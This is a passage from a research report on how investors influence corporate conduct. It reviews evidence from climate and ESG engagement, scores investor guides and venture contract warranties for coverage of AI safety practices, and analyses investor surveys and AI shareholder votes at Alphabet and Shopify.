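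The estimated 18 per cent fall in emissions is surprisingly large, though. SBTi's minimum for a target on absolute emissions was a cut of 4.2 per cent a year, or about 17 per cent over four years. If the letter had persuaded 6.4 per cent of its recipients to make exactly that cut and had no effect on the rest, average emissions across the group would have fallen by only about 1 per cent. To cause an 18 per cent fall, the letter must also have influenced many companies that never made a commitment, or that would have made one anyway. That could happen if a letter to the chairperson sets off a wider review. But chance may have inflated the estimate, and since companies report these emissions themselves, some may have changed how they count.

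Studies of climate pledges in general find much less. *Corporate net zero targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) examined promises to reach net zero emissions by around mid-century. Of 1,972 large companies, mostly in high-emitting industries, 70 had made such a promise by 2019 and 1,236 by 2024. The study compared companies before and after they made the promise, and matched them with similar companies that had not. It found no clear sign of large or immediate cuts in emissions. Most estimates pointed towards lower emissions but were too imprecise to rule out no change.

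Companies that made the pledge improved on some of the more demanding management practices, but the improvement often began before the announcement, and companies with stronger climate management were more likely to make the pledge. Companies that made no pledge caught up on basic practices. For investors, a pledge is therefore partly a sign of what the company was already doing.

*Emission Impossible* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that 84 per cent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, disclosed a climate target in 2025. About 58 per cent of those with a target for their direct emissions have reported flat or rising emissions since 2021. The targets may still have had some effect, since emissions might have risen faster without them. But an investor who judged these companies by their targets would have formed a much more favourable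 view of their progress than one who looked at their emissions.

### Extra money without a specific request

*Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?* (Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues, 2023) reports that 81 per cent of the self-described socially responsible funds in its sample said they press companies to improve, as well as picking stocks carefully. To check this claim, Heath and colleagues collected 18 measures of American companies' behaviour between 2010 and 2019, including toxic releases, workplace injuries, board diversity and employees' reviews of their employer.

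Companies in which responsible funds owned larger stakes behaved better. A one-standard-deviation increase in the funds' ownership was associated with roughly half the toxic emissions per dollar of sales. But the funds choose clean companies, so this difference would appear even if the funds had no influence.

Heath and colleagues avoided the problem by using the star ratings that the research firm Morningstar gives to funds. Savers put more money into funds with more stars. A fund just above the cut-off for an extra star is almost identical to one just below it but receives more money, so the companies it holds gain responsible shareholders more or less by chance. These companies did not change significantly on pollution, employee well-being or board diversity, even two or three years later. The results were about the same whether or not the funds claimed to press companies. The extra money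 also did not lead to more shareholder proposals on environmental and social matters, and the sample was large enough to detect a meaningful change.

The method measures what happens when responsible funds have a little more money, so it would miss a fund that makes an effective demand with its existing stake. The result does count against the idea that money with a responsible label improves companies merely by being invested in them. Heeb and two colleagues found similar evidence in a study of ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance criteria. After the rating agency MSCI downgraded companies, funds sold their shares, which then underperformed by 2.4 per cent over a year. The companies did not significantly change their capital spending, and the only practices they adjusted were in governance.

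### How often engagement succeeds

Investors who make specific requests report more success, but they usually measure that success themselves. *Active Ownership* (Karakaş, 2015) describes a study by Karakaş, Elroy Dimson and Xi Li of one large asset manager's dealings with 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. Of 2,152 sequences of letters, calls and meetings, 18 per cent succeeded. The rate was 24 per cent for corporate governance requests and 13 per cent for environmental and social ones, which also took more contacts per attempt. Success took a year and a half on average. Companies complied more often if they had a reputation to protect and the capacity to make the change.

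The companies' share prices rose 2.3 per cent more than those of comparable companies in the year after the first contact, and 7.1 per cent more where the request succeeded. Failed requests did not affect the price. So at least these requests did not hurt shareholders, which matters to an investor with a duty to earn a return.

It is harder to tell whether the asset manager caused the changes. In an earlier draft of the paper, Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2012) explain that a success is a "milestone" in the manager's own records. In one example, the manager contacted a technology company three times about the environment, and recorded a milestone when the company announced a recycling plan. But Greenpeace had publicly demanded that the company become greener before the manager got in touch, so the company might have been responding only to Greenpeace. Heeb and Kölbel worry more generally that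 fund managers, who have good access to executives, can ask for what a company already plans to do and count the result as a success. Random selection, as in their own experiment, rules this out.

*Coordinated Engagements* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2026) studies campaigns that investors ran together through the PRI and finds that a coalition does better when one investor leads and the others support it. In a presentation of the work, Dimson (2025) said that such coalitions were one and a half times as successful. According to a summary by Altiorem, the campaigns involved 1,654 engagements with 1,077 companies in 63 countries and succeeded 52.7 per cent of the time. That rate cannot be compared with the asset manager's 18 per cent, because different organisations chose the targets and kept the records.

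The average coalition had 26 members, 24 of them from outside the target company's country. This is evidence that investor pressure can cross borders, at least for environmental and social requests that many companies have already granted.

### How founders and venture investors react

The companies discussed so far are all large and listed. For start-ups, the closest experiment is *ESG Aversion* (Zhang and Zou, 2025). Zhang and Zou recruited 409 American founders and 129 venture investors and asked them to rate invented profiles of possible partners. They randomly gave some profiles an environmental, social or governance focus. Participants knew that their ratings would help to choose real introductions, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

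The label reduced interest on both sides. Founders were 5.7 per cent less interested in an investor with such a focus than in an otherwise identical one, and investors were 5.1 per cent less interested in a start-up with one. Founders' interest fell by about as much when an investor had never been an entrepreneur. Environmental labels reduced interest the most.

The main reason was financial, as participants thought that labelled partners would be less profitable and less likely to want to work with them. To find out whether participants also disliked the cause itself, Zhang and Zou offered extra introductions in exchange for part of a lottery prize, and promised that these would be as good a match as the usual ones. Founders were 32 per cent more likely to pay if the extra introductions favoured labelled partners, and investors were more than twice as likely, although only 59 investors took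 part in this test. An earlier paper by Zhang (2023), *Impact Investing and the Venture Capital Industry*, suggests that the pessimism about profits may be mistaken, because start-ups with a social mission went on to do better than others worldwide.

A venture fund known for demanding AI safety tests might meet the same reluctance. A penalty of 5 or 6 per cent would not exclude it from the market, but would add to its existing disadvantage when a popular start-up can choose among offers. However, the experiment measured only interest in a profile, and nobody signed a contract or changed a product. Founders may also respond better to "safety" than to "ESG", particularly if their customers ask about safety.

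### Paying for the label or for the amount of good

Fund managers have to please their customers, so it matters what those customers are willing to pay for. In *Do Investors Care About Impact?*, Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2022) offered experienced private investors a choice between an ordinary fund and one that also saved carbon dioxide. Investors were randomly split into two groups, and the fund saved half a tonne for one group and five tonnes for the other. Ten participants received a real investment of €1,000, and the researchers bought carbon offsets to match.

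The first group would pay an extra fee of €42 on average and the second €49, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Per tonne, the first group offered more than €80 and the second less than €10. In total, 95 per cent of participants remembered the exact amount of carbon, so they had not misread the offer. Investors who specialise in impact were no more sensitive to the amount (€48 against €50). When people saw funds side by side, they paid more for the better one, but how much more depended on which other funds were on the list. Heeb and colleagues conclude that people pay for the good feeling of having helped.

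This is a problem for the voting model in which each shareholder weighs the benefit to society against her own loss. If the size of the benefit hardly affects their choices, shareholders may back a cheap, symbolic safeguard as readily as an effective one. Fund managers also gain little by doing more than the label requires. Heeb and colleagues mention two experiments with contrary results, including an early version of *The moral preferences of investors* (Bonnefon, Landier and colleagues, 2025), in which willingness to pay rises with the amount of good done. They think the results may differ because of the units used, as people tend to ignore quantity when the benefit is not expressed in money. By that reasoning, investors would respond better to a dollar estimate of harm avoided than to a count of safety tests, if anyone could produce a credible estimate for AI.

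Retail investors are also too optimistic about the climate impact of green funds. In *Beliefs about the Climate Impact* (Heeb, Kölbel and Weder, 2026), the median retail investor expected a €10,000 investment in a green fund to offset 10 per cent of an average person's carbon footprint. The median academic expert expected 2 per cent, and the most common answer among experts was zero. Retail investors who learned what the experts thought lowered their estimates and were willing to pay less for the fund. The experts had more faith in shareholder engagement, and in giving capital to green companies that struggle to raise it.

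Such optimism could do harm if people saw green funds as a substitute for legislation. Heeb and three other researchers tested this on 2,051 Swiss people shortly before a referendum on a climate law. The chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund did not reduce their support for the law, measured by donations and voting intentions.

### Which features could carry over to AI

The index provider asked companies for something cheap, with a standard definition, that anyone could check in a public register. Investors could make similar requests of AI companies, such as publishing a safety policy, obtaining a certificate from an outside auditor, or naming a director responsible for AI risk. Hundreds of companies that use AI in their products could agree to any of these within a year, and an index provider could repeat the experiment by writing to a random half of them.

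None of the experiments above tested a request as costly as asking a frontier developer to delay a model, which would immediately reduce the developer's revenue and benefit its rivals. There is also no agreed standard for how long a delay should be, and outsiders would struggle to tell a delay for safety from an ordinary engineering problem. The one letter that worked had an effect on about one company in twenty. That effect was barely distinguishable from chance among 1,227 companies, so no experiment on a handful of frontier developers could detect one of the same size.

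The gap between promises and conduct would also be harder to see in AI safety than in climate. Climate researchers disagree about how to measure emissions, but they share a unit, the tonne. Nobody has a comparable unit for how thoroughly a developer tests its models. An investor might see that a company had published a safety policy and never learn that it had cut its tests short.

The letter experiment is also weaker evidence that markets act ahead of law than it first appears. The index provider's rules follow an EU regulation on climate benchmarks, and the chief executive's letter mentioned the obligations under that regulation. Private finance did spread the EU's standard to companies in many countries, including some outside the EU.

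## What investors' guides, contracts and surveys show

Investors in AI have written several kinds of documents, including scoring frameworks, voluntary commitments, due-diligence questions and model contract clauses, that could contain requests as specific as the index provider's. Nearly all of these documents deal with the everyday use of AI, and few of their questions would be hard for a frontier developer to answer.

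### Scoring a bank with the ESG-AI framework

The most detailed public guide comes from Australia, where researchers at the national science agency CSIRO and the fund manager Alphinity released an "ESG-AI framework" in April 2024. *Integrating ESG and AI* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) describes how they built it. In 2023 they interviewed 28 Australian and global companies about responsible AI. Thirty-four per cent of the companies they invited declined, some because they had barely started using AI and others because they feared the market's reaction. Of those that took part, 40 per cent had an internal policy on responsible AI and 10 per cent had published one. The companies that declined probably had less to show, so the rates among large companies in general may have been lower.

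An investor could apply the framework to a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants. In the first part, the investor rates this use of AI rather than the bank itself. The investor rates its legal risk, how many of nine environmental and social topics it affects, and whether its effects stay within one industry or reach the whole economy. Credit scoring is high legal risk under the framework's definition, which follows the EU AI Act. In Lee and colleagues' example, it affects six topics, including human rights, privacy and jobs, which counts as a medium impact, and they rate its reach as economy-wide. The investor adds up the three ratings to get a high, medium or low level of importance, and can overrule the result.

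Good and bad effects count equally in this sum. An AI system that helped on eight topics and did no harm would get the highest impact rating. So the first part helps an investor decide which companies to question, but it does not measure danger.

The second part gives the bank a point for each of ten indicators of good governance. Say it earns six:

- a board committee oversees AI
- one director has a strong background in technology
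- its internal policy covers sensitive uses
- a named person is responsible for AI
- staff receive training
- the bank logs AI incidents internally

The bank misses four points because it has not published its policy, set targets, built the policy into its other processes or reported any figures to outsiders. Six points is a medium score, and eight is high. The bank could reach eight by publishing the policy and setting a target for how many staff to train, without changing how it scores loan applicants.

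The third part has 42 detailed questions, grouped under eight ethical principles, and the investor scores each answer from 0 to 5. A 0 means the company gave no evidence, and a 5 means its disclosure was so complete that the investor needs nothing more. Suppose the bank gets 3 for measuring AI risks, 4 for defining who is responsible, 2 for managing its suppliers and 0 for reporting serious incidents to outsiders. Its average on accountability is 2.25, which is rated weak under the framework. If it then published a full account of how it would report incidents, the 0 could become a 5, raising the average to 3.5, or moderate.

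The scale measures how much a company discloses, so read literally, it would give full marks to a bank that described a poor testing programme in thorough detail. Investors can correct for this because Lee and colleagues leave the final grade to their judgement, but they could not tell from the scores alone that a correction was needed.

An investor can also filter the questions for companies that build foundation models, which leaves 13 mandatory and eight optional ones. Lee and colleagues also suggest six mandatory measurements for these companies: energy use, greenhouse gas emissions, waste, accuracy, model size and training time. A developer could report all six without checking whether its model could help someone make a weapon.

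Just over half of the 42 questions come from the EU AI Act, which EU governments approved a month after the framework's release, so an Australian fund that uses them is asking Australian companies questions drawn from EU law. More than 1,000 people downloaded the report in its first week, and about 100 downloaded the scoring toolkit, which required contact details. Those figures show interest in the framework, but not how many investors used it.

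### Voluntary commitments and due-diligence tools

In November 2023 Responsible Innovation Labs, a non-profit group of technology investors and executives, published five commitments for start-ups and the funds that back them. Signatories promised to build support for responsible AI inside their organisations, be open about how they use it, forecast its risks and benefits, audit and test products, and keep improving them. Thirty-five firms signed at launch, including General Catalyst and Insight Partners. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler later counted more than 100 signatories and predicted that they would want to see testing plans and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a product misbehave.

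The group's *Overview* of the project had promised an "accountability mechanism". But the commitments are not binding, and InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* (2023) reports that investors and start-ups have to enforce them on each other. Gaurab Bansal, who ran the group, hoped they would do so. That seems optimistic, since a founder who needs money is unlikely to complain that a fund asks too little about testing.

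Some investors rejected the idea outright. Government Technology's *Tech leaders release AI safety principles with federal backing* reports that Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, shared the announcement with the comment "Absolutely not." A founder who dislikes a signatory's questions can therefore turn to at least one very large fund, which is the weakness that the theory of competing funds predicts.

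Lowenstein Sandler presents the commitments as industry acting before regulation. No US law required them, but the Commerce Department gave feedback on the text and the Commerce Secretary attended the launch. The launch followed a set of White House commitments by seven large AI companies and an executive order on AI. By 2025 the non-profit, the Startups & Society Initiative, had shifted its emphasis towards helping founders directly. It described its work as coaching, practical frameworks and community, meant to help founders make better decisions faster.

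The newest tool for venture funds appeared in December 2025. Reframe Venture and ImpactVC, two networks of venture investors, wrote it with the Project Liberty Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for people to have more control over their data. According to the institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025), the tool's questions vary with a start-up's industry and stage. They help an investor find blind spots in the start-up's technology and governance, and judge whether it depends too heavily on one supplier's model, which is mainly a commercial risk.

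Reframe Venture's *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up* (2025) stresses that the tool is meant to help investors decide which questions are worth asking, and is not a form to send to founders. This avoids the box-ticking that makes questionnaires useless, but funds will not collect comparable answers that someone could check a year later. Reframe Venture advertises the accompanying primer as containing "no superintelligence talk".

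A few funds have written their own guides. Radical Ventures turned its internal checks on AI companies into an open-source framework and invited other funds to publish redacted cases of how they had used it. Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security* is unusual in telling investors to insist on "a vigorous monitoring and management program" for as long as they hold the investment. It is mainly about keeping technology away from hostile states and criminals.

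The texts that limited partners (LPs) use are more general. Pandian and Dunbar say that 37 funds and LPs helped to adapt the questionnaire described earlier, PRI's *Venture Capital Responsible Investment DDQ* (2022), from a private equity version. Its checklist of documents that LPs could request includes a code of conduct, an exclusion policy and a whistleblowing policy, but has no entry for AI. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, published its views on responsible AI in 2023. It expects boards to be accountable for AI, and companies to be transparent about their AI systems and manage the risks. Because these requests are so general, each company can decide for itself what would satisfy them.

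### What start-ups promise in model contracts

Contracts may be stronger than guides, because a company can be liable for breaking them. In the United States, NVCA's model stock purchase agreement includes a warranty about generative AI. Day Pitney's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Representations and Warranties Emerge in Venture Financing Transactions* (2024) describes its three parts. The company states that it uses generative AI tools in line with their licences and the law, that it does not enter confidential or sensitive personal information into tools that learn from what users type, and that it has not used the tools in a way that would weaken its ownership of its intellectual property.

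The clause can change what a company does. According to Day Pitney, a start-up that wants to sign truthfully must control what its staff type into chatbots, and probably must pay for versions that do not train on users' input. But these steps mostly protect the company's secrets and property, and therefore the investor's money. The clause covers only legal compliance, data and copyright. NVCA's *Model Legal Documents* does not list AI safety among the changes in its October 2025 revision.

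The AI warranties in the British model subscription agreement go further than the American clause. The British Private Equity and Venture Capital Association (BVCA), now called UK Private Capital, added them in February 2025. Orrick's *Part 1* (2026), a law firm's guide for German start-ups, compares the two. The British warranties apply to all AI, not only generative tools. They cover the lawful collection of training data, and state that the company's systems do not produce inaccurate or biased results, pose a risk or cause harm. The company must also have governance policies and be able to explain its AI's decisions to a regulator.

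Almost no AI company could sign a warranty that its system poses no risk, so lawyers soften it. The model text includes optional wording that limits the warranty on AI legislation to what the company is aware of, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *Updates to the model documents* (2025) notes that the 2025 edition removed language covering what the company's managers ought to have known. The company must still make reasonable enquiries of named people.

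Founders can also disclose exceptions to a warranty. If a start-up has never tested its hiring tool for bias, it can say so in a disclosure letter attached to the contract. The investor can then ask for a lower price or walk away, but the start-up does not have to run the test. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises on many of these deals, says that American investors use warranties mainly to get information quickly, not to claim damages later.

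Both sets of clauses describe the company on the day of the deal. To control what it does afterwards, an investor needs an undertaking, a promise about future conduct. UK Private Capital's *Model Documents for Early Stage Investments* (2025) lists the undertakings that the same revision added or updated, which cover bribery, money laundering, tax evasion, sanctions, and governance and financial policies. AI appears only among the warranties. An investor who uses the template unchanged therefore gets a continuing promise about bribery but none about testing AI.

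The 2025 revision also made it easier to keep information from some investors. Davis Polk's *BVCA updates its model documents* explains that a board may now withhold or redact information if it is commercially sensitive or if an investor's interests conflict with the company's. This protects a start-up when one of its investors is a cloud company that sells a competing model, but it could also keep safety test results from the investor best able to understand them.

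These templates carry conditions across borders. American investors bring the NVCA wording to Germany, while Orrick's *Part 2* (2026) advises German founders to prefer the British wording if they want to state that they comply with EU law. It also tells them to expect questions from investors about the EU AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

### Which safety practices the texts cover

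The table compares five of these texts on six practices that could reduce serious harm. A dash means the published questions, commitments or clause summaries do not mention the practice, though an investor may still ask about it. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards.

| Practice | ESG-AI framework | Responsible Innovation Labs | Reframe Venture toolkit | NVCA clause | BVCA warranties |
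|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | – | – | – | – | – |
| Testing by outsiders | – | Audits, not necessarily by outsiders | – | – | – |
| Incident reporting | Inside the company and to outsiders | – | – | – | – |
| Security of model weights | Cyber security in general | – | – | – | – |
| Limits on what AI agents may do | – | – | – | – | – |
| Board oversight | Two of the ten indicators | Support within the organisation | Governance in general | – | Governance policies |

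An innocent explanation for the empty first row is that most companies that receive these questions buy or adapt a model someone else trained. They could not test it for dangerous capabilities even if an investor asked, and the weights usually belong to the supplier.

The gap on limits for agents is harder to explain, because any start-up that sells an agent decides what it may do without a person's approval. The underwriters' questions that Trout and colleagues list do cover these limits. Age probably explains some of the gap, since the two texts that cover safety most fully date from 2023 and early 2024, before agents were common. Investors are catching up. Paul Fehlinger, who leads the Project Liberty Institute's work with investors, argues in ImpactAlpha's *Investing with AI, investing in AI* that due diligence should now extend to a product's autonomy, oversight and safety.

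### What a false warranty costs a founder

According to DWF's *Limitations of liability in venture capital transactions* (2024), a company's liability to an investor for a false warranty is normally capped at the amount invested plus the cost of recovering it. Suppose a British start-up raises £4 million from an investor and warrants that its hiring tool does not produce biased results. If the warranty is false and the investor loses £600,000, the investor could claim the full £600,000 from the company because the loss is below the cap.

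Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025) points out, however, that the company would pay a successful claim with money the investor had just put in, and that an investor usually needs the consent of most or all shareholders to bring one. Winning would drain the start-up of cash and damage relations with the people the investment depends on. Wilson Sonsini says that investors rarely sue unless there is something close to fraud, partly because other founders would hear about it.

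Founders seldom give the warranties personally. American investors generally don't ask them to, and since 2023 the British model documents have made only the company liable, though Norton Rose Fulbright says many investors still press founders to sign. When founders do sign, Ashfords' *Warranties* describes a cap of one year's salary as standard in many deals, and Wilson Sonsini gives a range of one to two years' salary. Under those caps, a founder earning £120,000 would owe at most £120,000 to £240,000 of the £600,000. Triniti's *Startup and Venture Capital Journal* reports that Finland's model agreement is stricter on founders, limiting their liability to 30 per cent of the price the investor paid or the value of their shares, whichever is lower.

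Time limits further reduce the founder's risk. DWF says investors typically have 18 months to two years to give notice of a claim. With that limit, the founder would owe nothing under the warranty for a flaw in an AI system that caused no visible harm until the third year.

The caps commonly don't apply if the founder lied or deliberately hid something. A founder therefore has a strong reason not to claim tests that were never run, but much less reason to run them.

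### What investors say in surveys

Reframe Venture ran the main survey of investors' views on AI with the Project Liberty Institute and ImpactVC between September 2025 and February 2026. It covers 56 venture capital professionals in North America, Europe and elsewhere. The researchers also interviewed 30 venture investors and limited partners. The results come from the Project Liberty Institute's *Pioneering VC Survey* (2026) and *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, an ImpactAlpha article by Oliver Nixon, who led the research.

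| Respondents' view | Share of the 56 |
|---|---|
| Companies with stronger responsible AI practices are more likely to succeed financially | 73% |
| There are significant opportunities in tools that make AI trustworthy | 91% |
| AI could disempower the people who use it, which concerns them | 84% |
| Their own firm is good at assessing AI risk | 14% |
| Their firm has enough expertise on responsible AI | 27% |
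| They are confident about ESG in general | 74% |

About 41 people thought that responsible AI pays, and about eight thought that their own firm was good at judging AI risk. The Project Liberty Institute put the investment opportunity in its headline. Nixon focused on the gap between the two figures, writing that "belief without implementation is just talk".

Investors may be sincere despite this gap, since it is easier to agree that responsible companies do better than to assess a start-up's model, which takes skills that most venture funds have never needed. Respondents also complained about regulation, more about its uncertainty than its cost, because they did not want to spend money preparing for rules that might change. On this account, unsettled law has delayed investors' action rather than prompting them to act in place of regulators.

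The sample limits what the figures can support. Reframe Venture invited its members to take the anonymous, eight-to-ten-minute survey in newsletters, and ImpactVC circulated it to its own network. By early December 50 people had responded and the organisers hoped for 100, but the final total was 56. ImpactVC alone has more than 700 members, so fewer than one in ten of those who could have answered did, and the rest might have answered differently.

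People who join a network for responsible investment, read its newsletter and volunteer for a survey about responsible AI almost certainly care more about the subject than the average venture investor. The 73 per cent is therefore probably too high for the industry. The 14 per cent probably is too, since funds that ignore the subject are unlikely to be good at it, although well-informed people may judge their own firms more harshly. The finding that skill is low is therefore the more reliable of the two. With only 56 answers, the figures could also be off by about ten percentage points in either direction by chance alone.

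The organisers also have an interest in the results. Reframe Venture sells memberships and offers training in responsible AI, and a survey that finds strong belief and weak skills helps promote both.

The evidence on LPs is thinner. Fehlinger's article reports that three out of four LPs were worried about systemic risks from AI across the funds they invest in. The survey began at the February 2025 Paris summit, as part of a project on responsible investment in AI that later involved more than 60 institutions with over $5 trillion. The article does not give the number of respondents, and institutions that join such a project are likely to be worried already. The question also didn't cover what LPs had demanded of any fund.

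LPs appear to be asking about responsible AI more often. About half of the 56 venture investors expected it to come up the next time they raised money. Nixon found the increase mainly in the United States, where LPs ask directly about AI risk and avoid the politically charged label of ESG. European funds described the pressure as high but not rising, because they had faced regulation for longer. This suggests that American LPs are acting where there is little federal law, which is some of the better evidence that markets can act before regulators do. But Reframe Venture advises LPs to begin with simple qualitative questions, such as how a fund thinks about responsible AI, which a fund manager can answer without changing any investment.

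Investors' interest may also fade. UK Private Capital (2026) reports that sustainability and responsible investing got less attention than resilience, sovereignty and returns at the industry's large June conferences, though it argues that the need for AI governance has grown.

### Has a safety concern ever changed a deal?

The surveys would mean more if investors were known to have acted on their views. There appears to be no public case in which a venture fund refused to invest in an AI company, lowered its offer or added a condition because of how the company tested its models. The published accounts of the 2026 survey do not include the number of respondents who had done any of these things.

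Some reports come close to showing investors pushing companies to adopt safety practices. Orrick describes investors who demanded price adjustments and extra financial protection in AI deals, but they did so because they could not tell what the companies were worth. Fehlinger asks whether an investor could back a digital health company if nobody knew where its training data came from, or a tutoring company whose AI agents behaved unpredictably. These are plausible grounds for refusal, but he offers them as questions and names no deal. Nixon mentions funds such as Juniper Ventures that invest in start-ups working to make AI more secure. These funds may well help, since they pay for tools that others can use, but the companies they back had already chosen to work on safety.

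Nixon says responsible AI pays because large customers increasingly refuse to buy AI products that lack security and transparency. If so, a start-up that improves its testing after a funding round may be responding to its customers rather than its investors, which makes investors' influence harder to identify.

The absence of public cases is only weak evidence that refusals don't happen. Venture deals are private, funds rarely tell founders the real reason for a rejection, and a fund that publicly called a start-up unsafe would frighten off other start-ups. But the networks that promote responsible AI would gladly publicise a good example, even an anonymous one. LPs, who already ask funds for annual reports, could easily settle the matter by also asking how many AI deals each fund declined, repriced or amended because of a safety concern, and the reason for each.

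## Shareholder votes and engagement on AI

Shareholders have filed about 60 proposals on AI at American companies since 2024. Venture funds negotiate in private, but listed companies must publish the results of shareholder votes, so outsiders can see how many investors asked for a change, how many agreed, and what the company did next.

### How a proposal reaches the ballot

A shareholder proposal is a short request that an investor puts to a vote at a company's annual meeting. In the United States, Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, requires a company to include qualifying proposals alongside management's own in its proxy materials, the documents shareholders receive before they vote, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). The board usually adds a statement urging shareholders to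 vote against the proposal.

Most proposals are advisory because state law generally gives the board, not the shareholders, the job of running the business. A proposal that ordered a company to test its models would probably be improper under state law, and the company could leave it out of its proxy materials. Filers therefore ask the board to publish a report or adopt a policy, and the board may refuse even if a majority votes in favour. Proposals that avoid this by amending the company's bylaws are rare.

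Attanayake (2026) notes in *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* that companies can still feel pressure to respond to shareholder proposals. Investors may vote against directors who ignore a proposal that received strong support. Companies can also offer concessions before the vote in exchange for the filer withdrawing the proposal, so even a proposal with no chance of passing may lead to a concession.

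### The record from 2024 to 2026

Sources differ on what counts as an AI proposal. *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Tonello, 2026) gives the count from The Conference Board, a business research group, while *Proxy Season Highlights* (Goldberg, Mencher and Flynn, 2025) uses a narrower definition. PRI (2025) includes requests that companies follow a voluntary Canadian code on AI. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (Mishra, 2026) reports figures from ISS, which advises institutions on how to vote, and *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) comes from Glass Lewis, ISS's main competitor.

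| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals filed (Tonello) | 19 | 18 | 24 |
| Proposals filed (Goldberg and colleagues) | 13 | 11 | – |
| Proposals filed (PRI) | 12 | 23 | – |
| Average support (Goldberg and colleagues) | 22.6% | 14.7% | – |
| Average support (Mishra) | – | 10.4% | 7.8% |
| Average support at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta (Glass Lewis) | 21.4% | 9.8% | 7.6% |

The number of AI proposals has stayed fairly steady, while support has fallen on every measure. Support is low partly because of founders' votes at Alphabet and Meta. According to IPE, a Morningstar study of 15 AI proposals from 2024 and 2025 adjusted for this kind of distortion and found average support of 30 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for other environmental and social proposals.

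No AI proposal passed in 2026, and none appears to have passed in the two years before. Of the 24 that Tonello counts for 2026, 15 went to a vote, companies excluded four, and filers withdrew five. Seven concerned AI's environmental footprint, such as data centres' use of power and water, and six asked for more board oversight. The rest covered subjects such as data security, jobs, military uses, misinformation and bias. *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (Mishra 2025), an earlier ISS review, lists similar subjects, along with child safety and weapons development. Neither list includes testing models for dangerous capabilities or securing their weights.

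Investors preferred proposals on narrow operational questions. Proposals on water, energy, climate commitments and data averaged between 10 and 22 per cent support, according to Tonello, while those seeking new oversight structures got 4 per cent at most. At Amazon, 18.4 per cent supported a report on whether data centres would stop the company meeting its climate targets, but only 0.001 per cent supported an AI advisory council focused on workers. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to override a board unless the filer has identified a clear problem and a sensible remedy. By that standard, a request for safety testing might do better than a request for a committee, but the filer would have to show what was wrong with the existing tests, which outsiders rarely know.

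Concessions are harder to trace than votes because the published counts do not give the terms on which filers withdrew the five proposals. In Canada, the investor group MÉDAC tried to spread an existing government AI code through proposals asking 14 companies to sign it. *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that nine of these proposals failed at a vote and that MÉDAC withdrew others after talks, including one at Power Corporation of Canada. Support in the nine votes ranged from 3.68 per cent at the engineering firm AtkinsRéalis to 17.4 per cent at TD Bank (Deschamps, 2026).

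Companies may also have less reason to negotiate than before. Filers withdrew 54 environmental and social proposals of all kinds in the first half of 2026, down from 132 a year earlier. Mishra attributes most of the fall to fewer filings, but adds that companies probably negotiate less when they expect a proposal to get little support.

### Alphabet's Proposal 11

The most prominent AI vote of 2026 concerned governments' use of Google's cloud and AI services. Proposal 11 asked Alphabet, Google's parent, to report on how gaps in its policies could let customers use its products for surveillance, censorship, profiling and targeting, and to recommend remedies. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) describes the campaign, in which Zevin Asset Management led a coalition of more than 40 investors with a combined $1.15 trillion under management. The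 coalition cited Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government, and Alphabet's decision in 2025 to drop its pledge not to build weapons or certain surveillance tools. Zevin's Marcela Pinilla wanted to know whether Google could see how a government used its tools, and whether it would intervene if it found misuse.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund announced that it would vote for the proposal, against the advice of Alphabet's board. The board replied that the company already had a privacy framework with several layers and disclosed a great deal. The investors did not expect to win but hoped the pressure would lead to a serious review.

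On 5 June the proposal received 6.01 per cent of the vote. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by the data provider sec-api, shows how far the company's share structure settled that result in advance. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class C shares carry none, and Class B shares, which insiders hold and do not trade, carry ten. Class B shares make up 6.9 per cent of all shares but carry 58.9 per cent of the votes. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control 52.7 per cent of the votes.

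Shareholders cast 12.37 billion votes on Proposal 11, counting abstentions, and 744 million were in favour. If all 8.36 billion Class B votes went against it, other shares accounted for 4.01 billion votes, of which 18.5 per cent were in favour. Excluding only Page's and Brin's votes gives about 15 per cent. Both percentages are estimates because Alphabet does not publish results by class. With all Class B votes against it, the proposal would have received only about 32 per cent even if every other vote had been in favour.

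The coalition's members managed $1.15 trillion in total but held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares, or 0.05 per cent of the company. The shares voted in favour were worth roughly $270 billion at Alphabet's market value at the time, so nearly all the support came from investors outside the coalition, including Norway's fund. A small group with a specific request persuaded much larger holders, although Alphabet appears not to have produced the report.

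### Shopify's AI policy

Eleven days later, shareholders of Shopify, a Canadian company that makes software for online shops, voted on a broader request. The Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE), acting for the pension plan of the United Church of Canada, asked for a company-wide policy on AI use that respected human rights and international standards. SHARE (2026) argued that Shopify needed one because it was expanding its use of generative AI and of agents that shop for customers. Shopify's board called the proposal a "solution in search of a problem" and accused SHARE of sending the same template to companies regardless of what they do.

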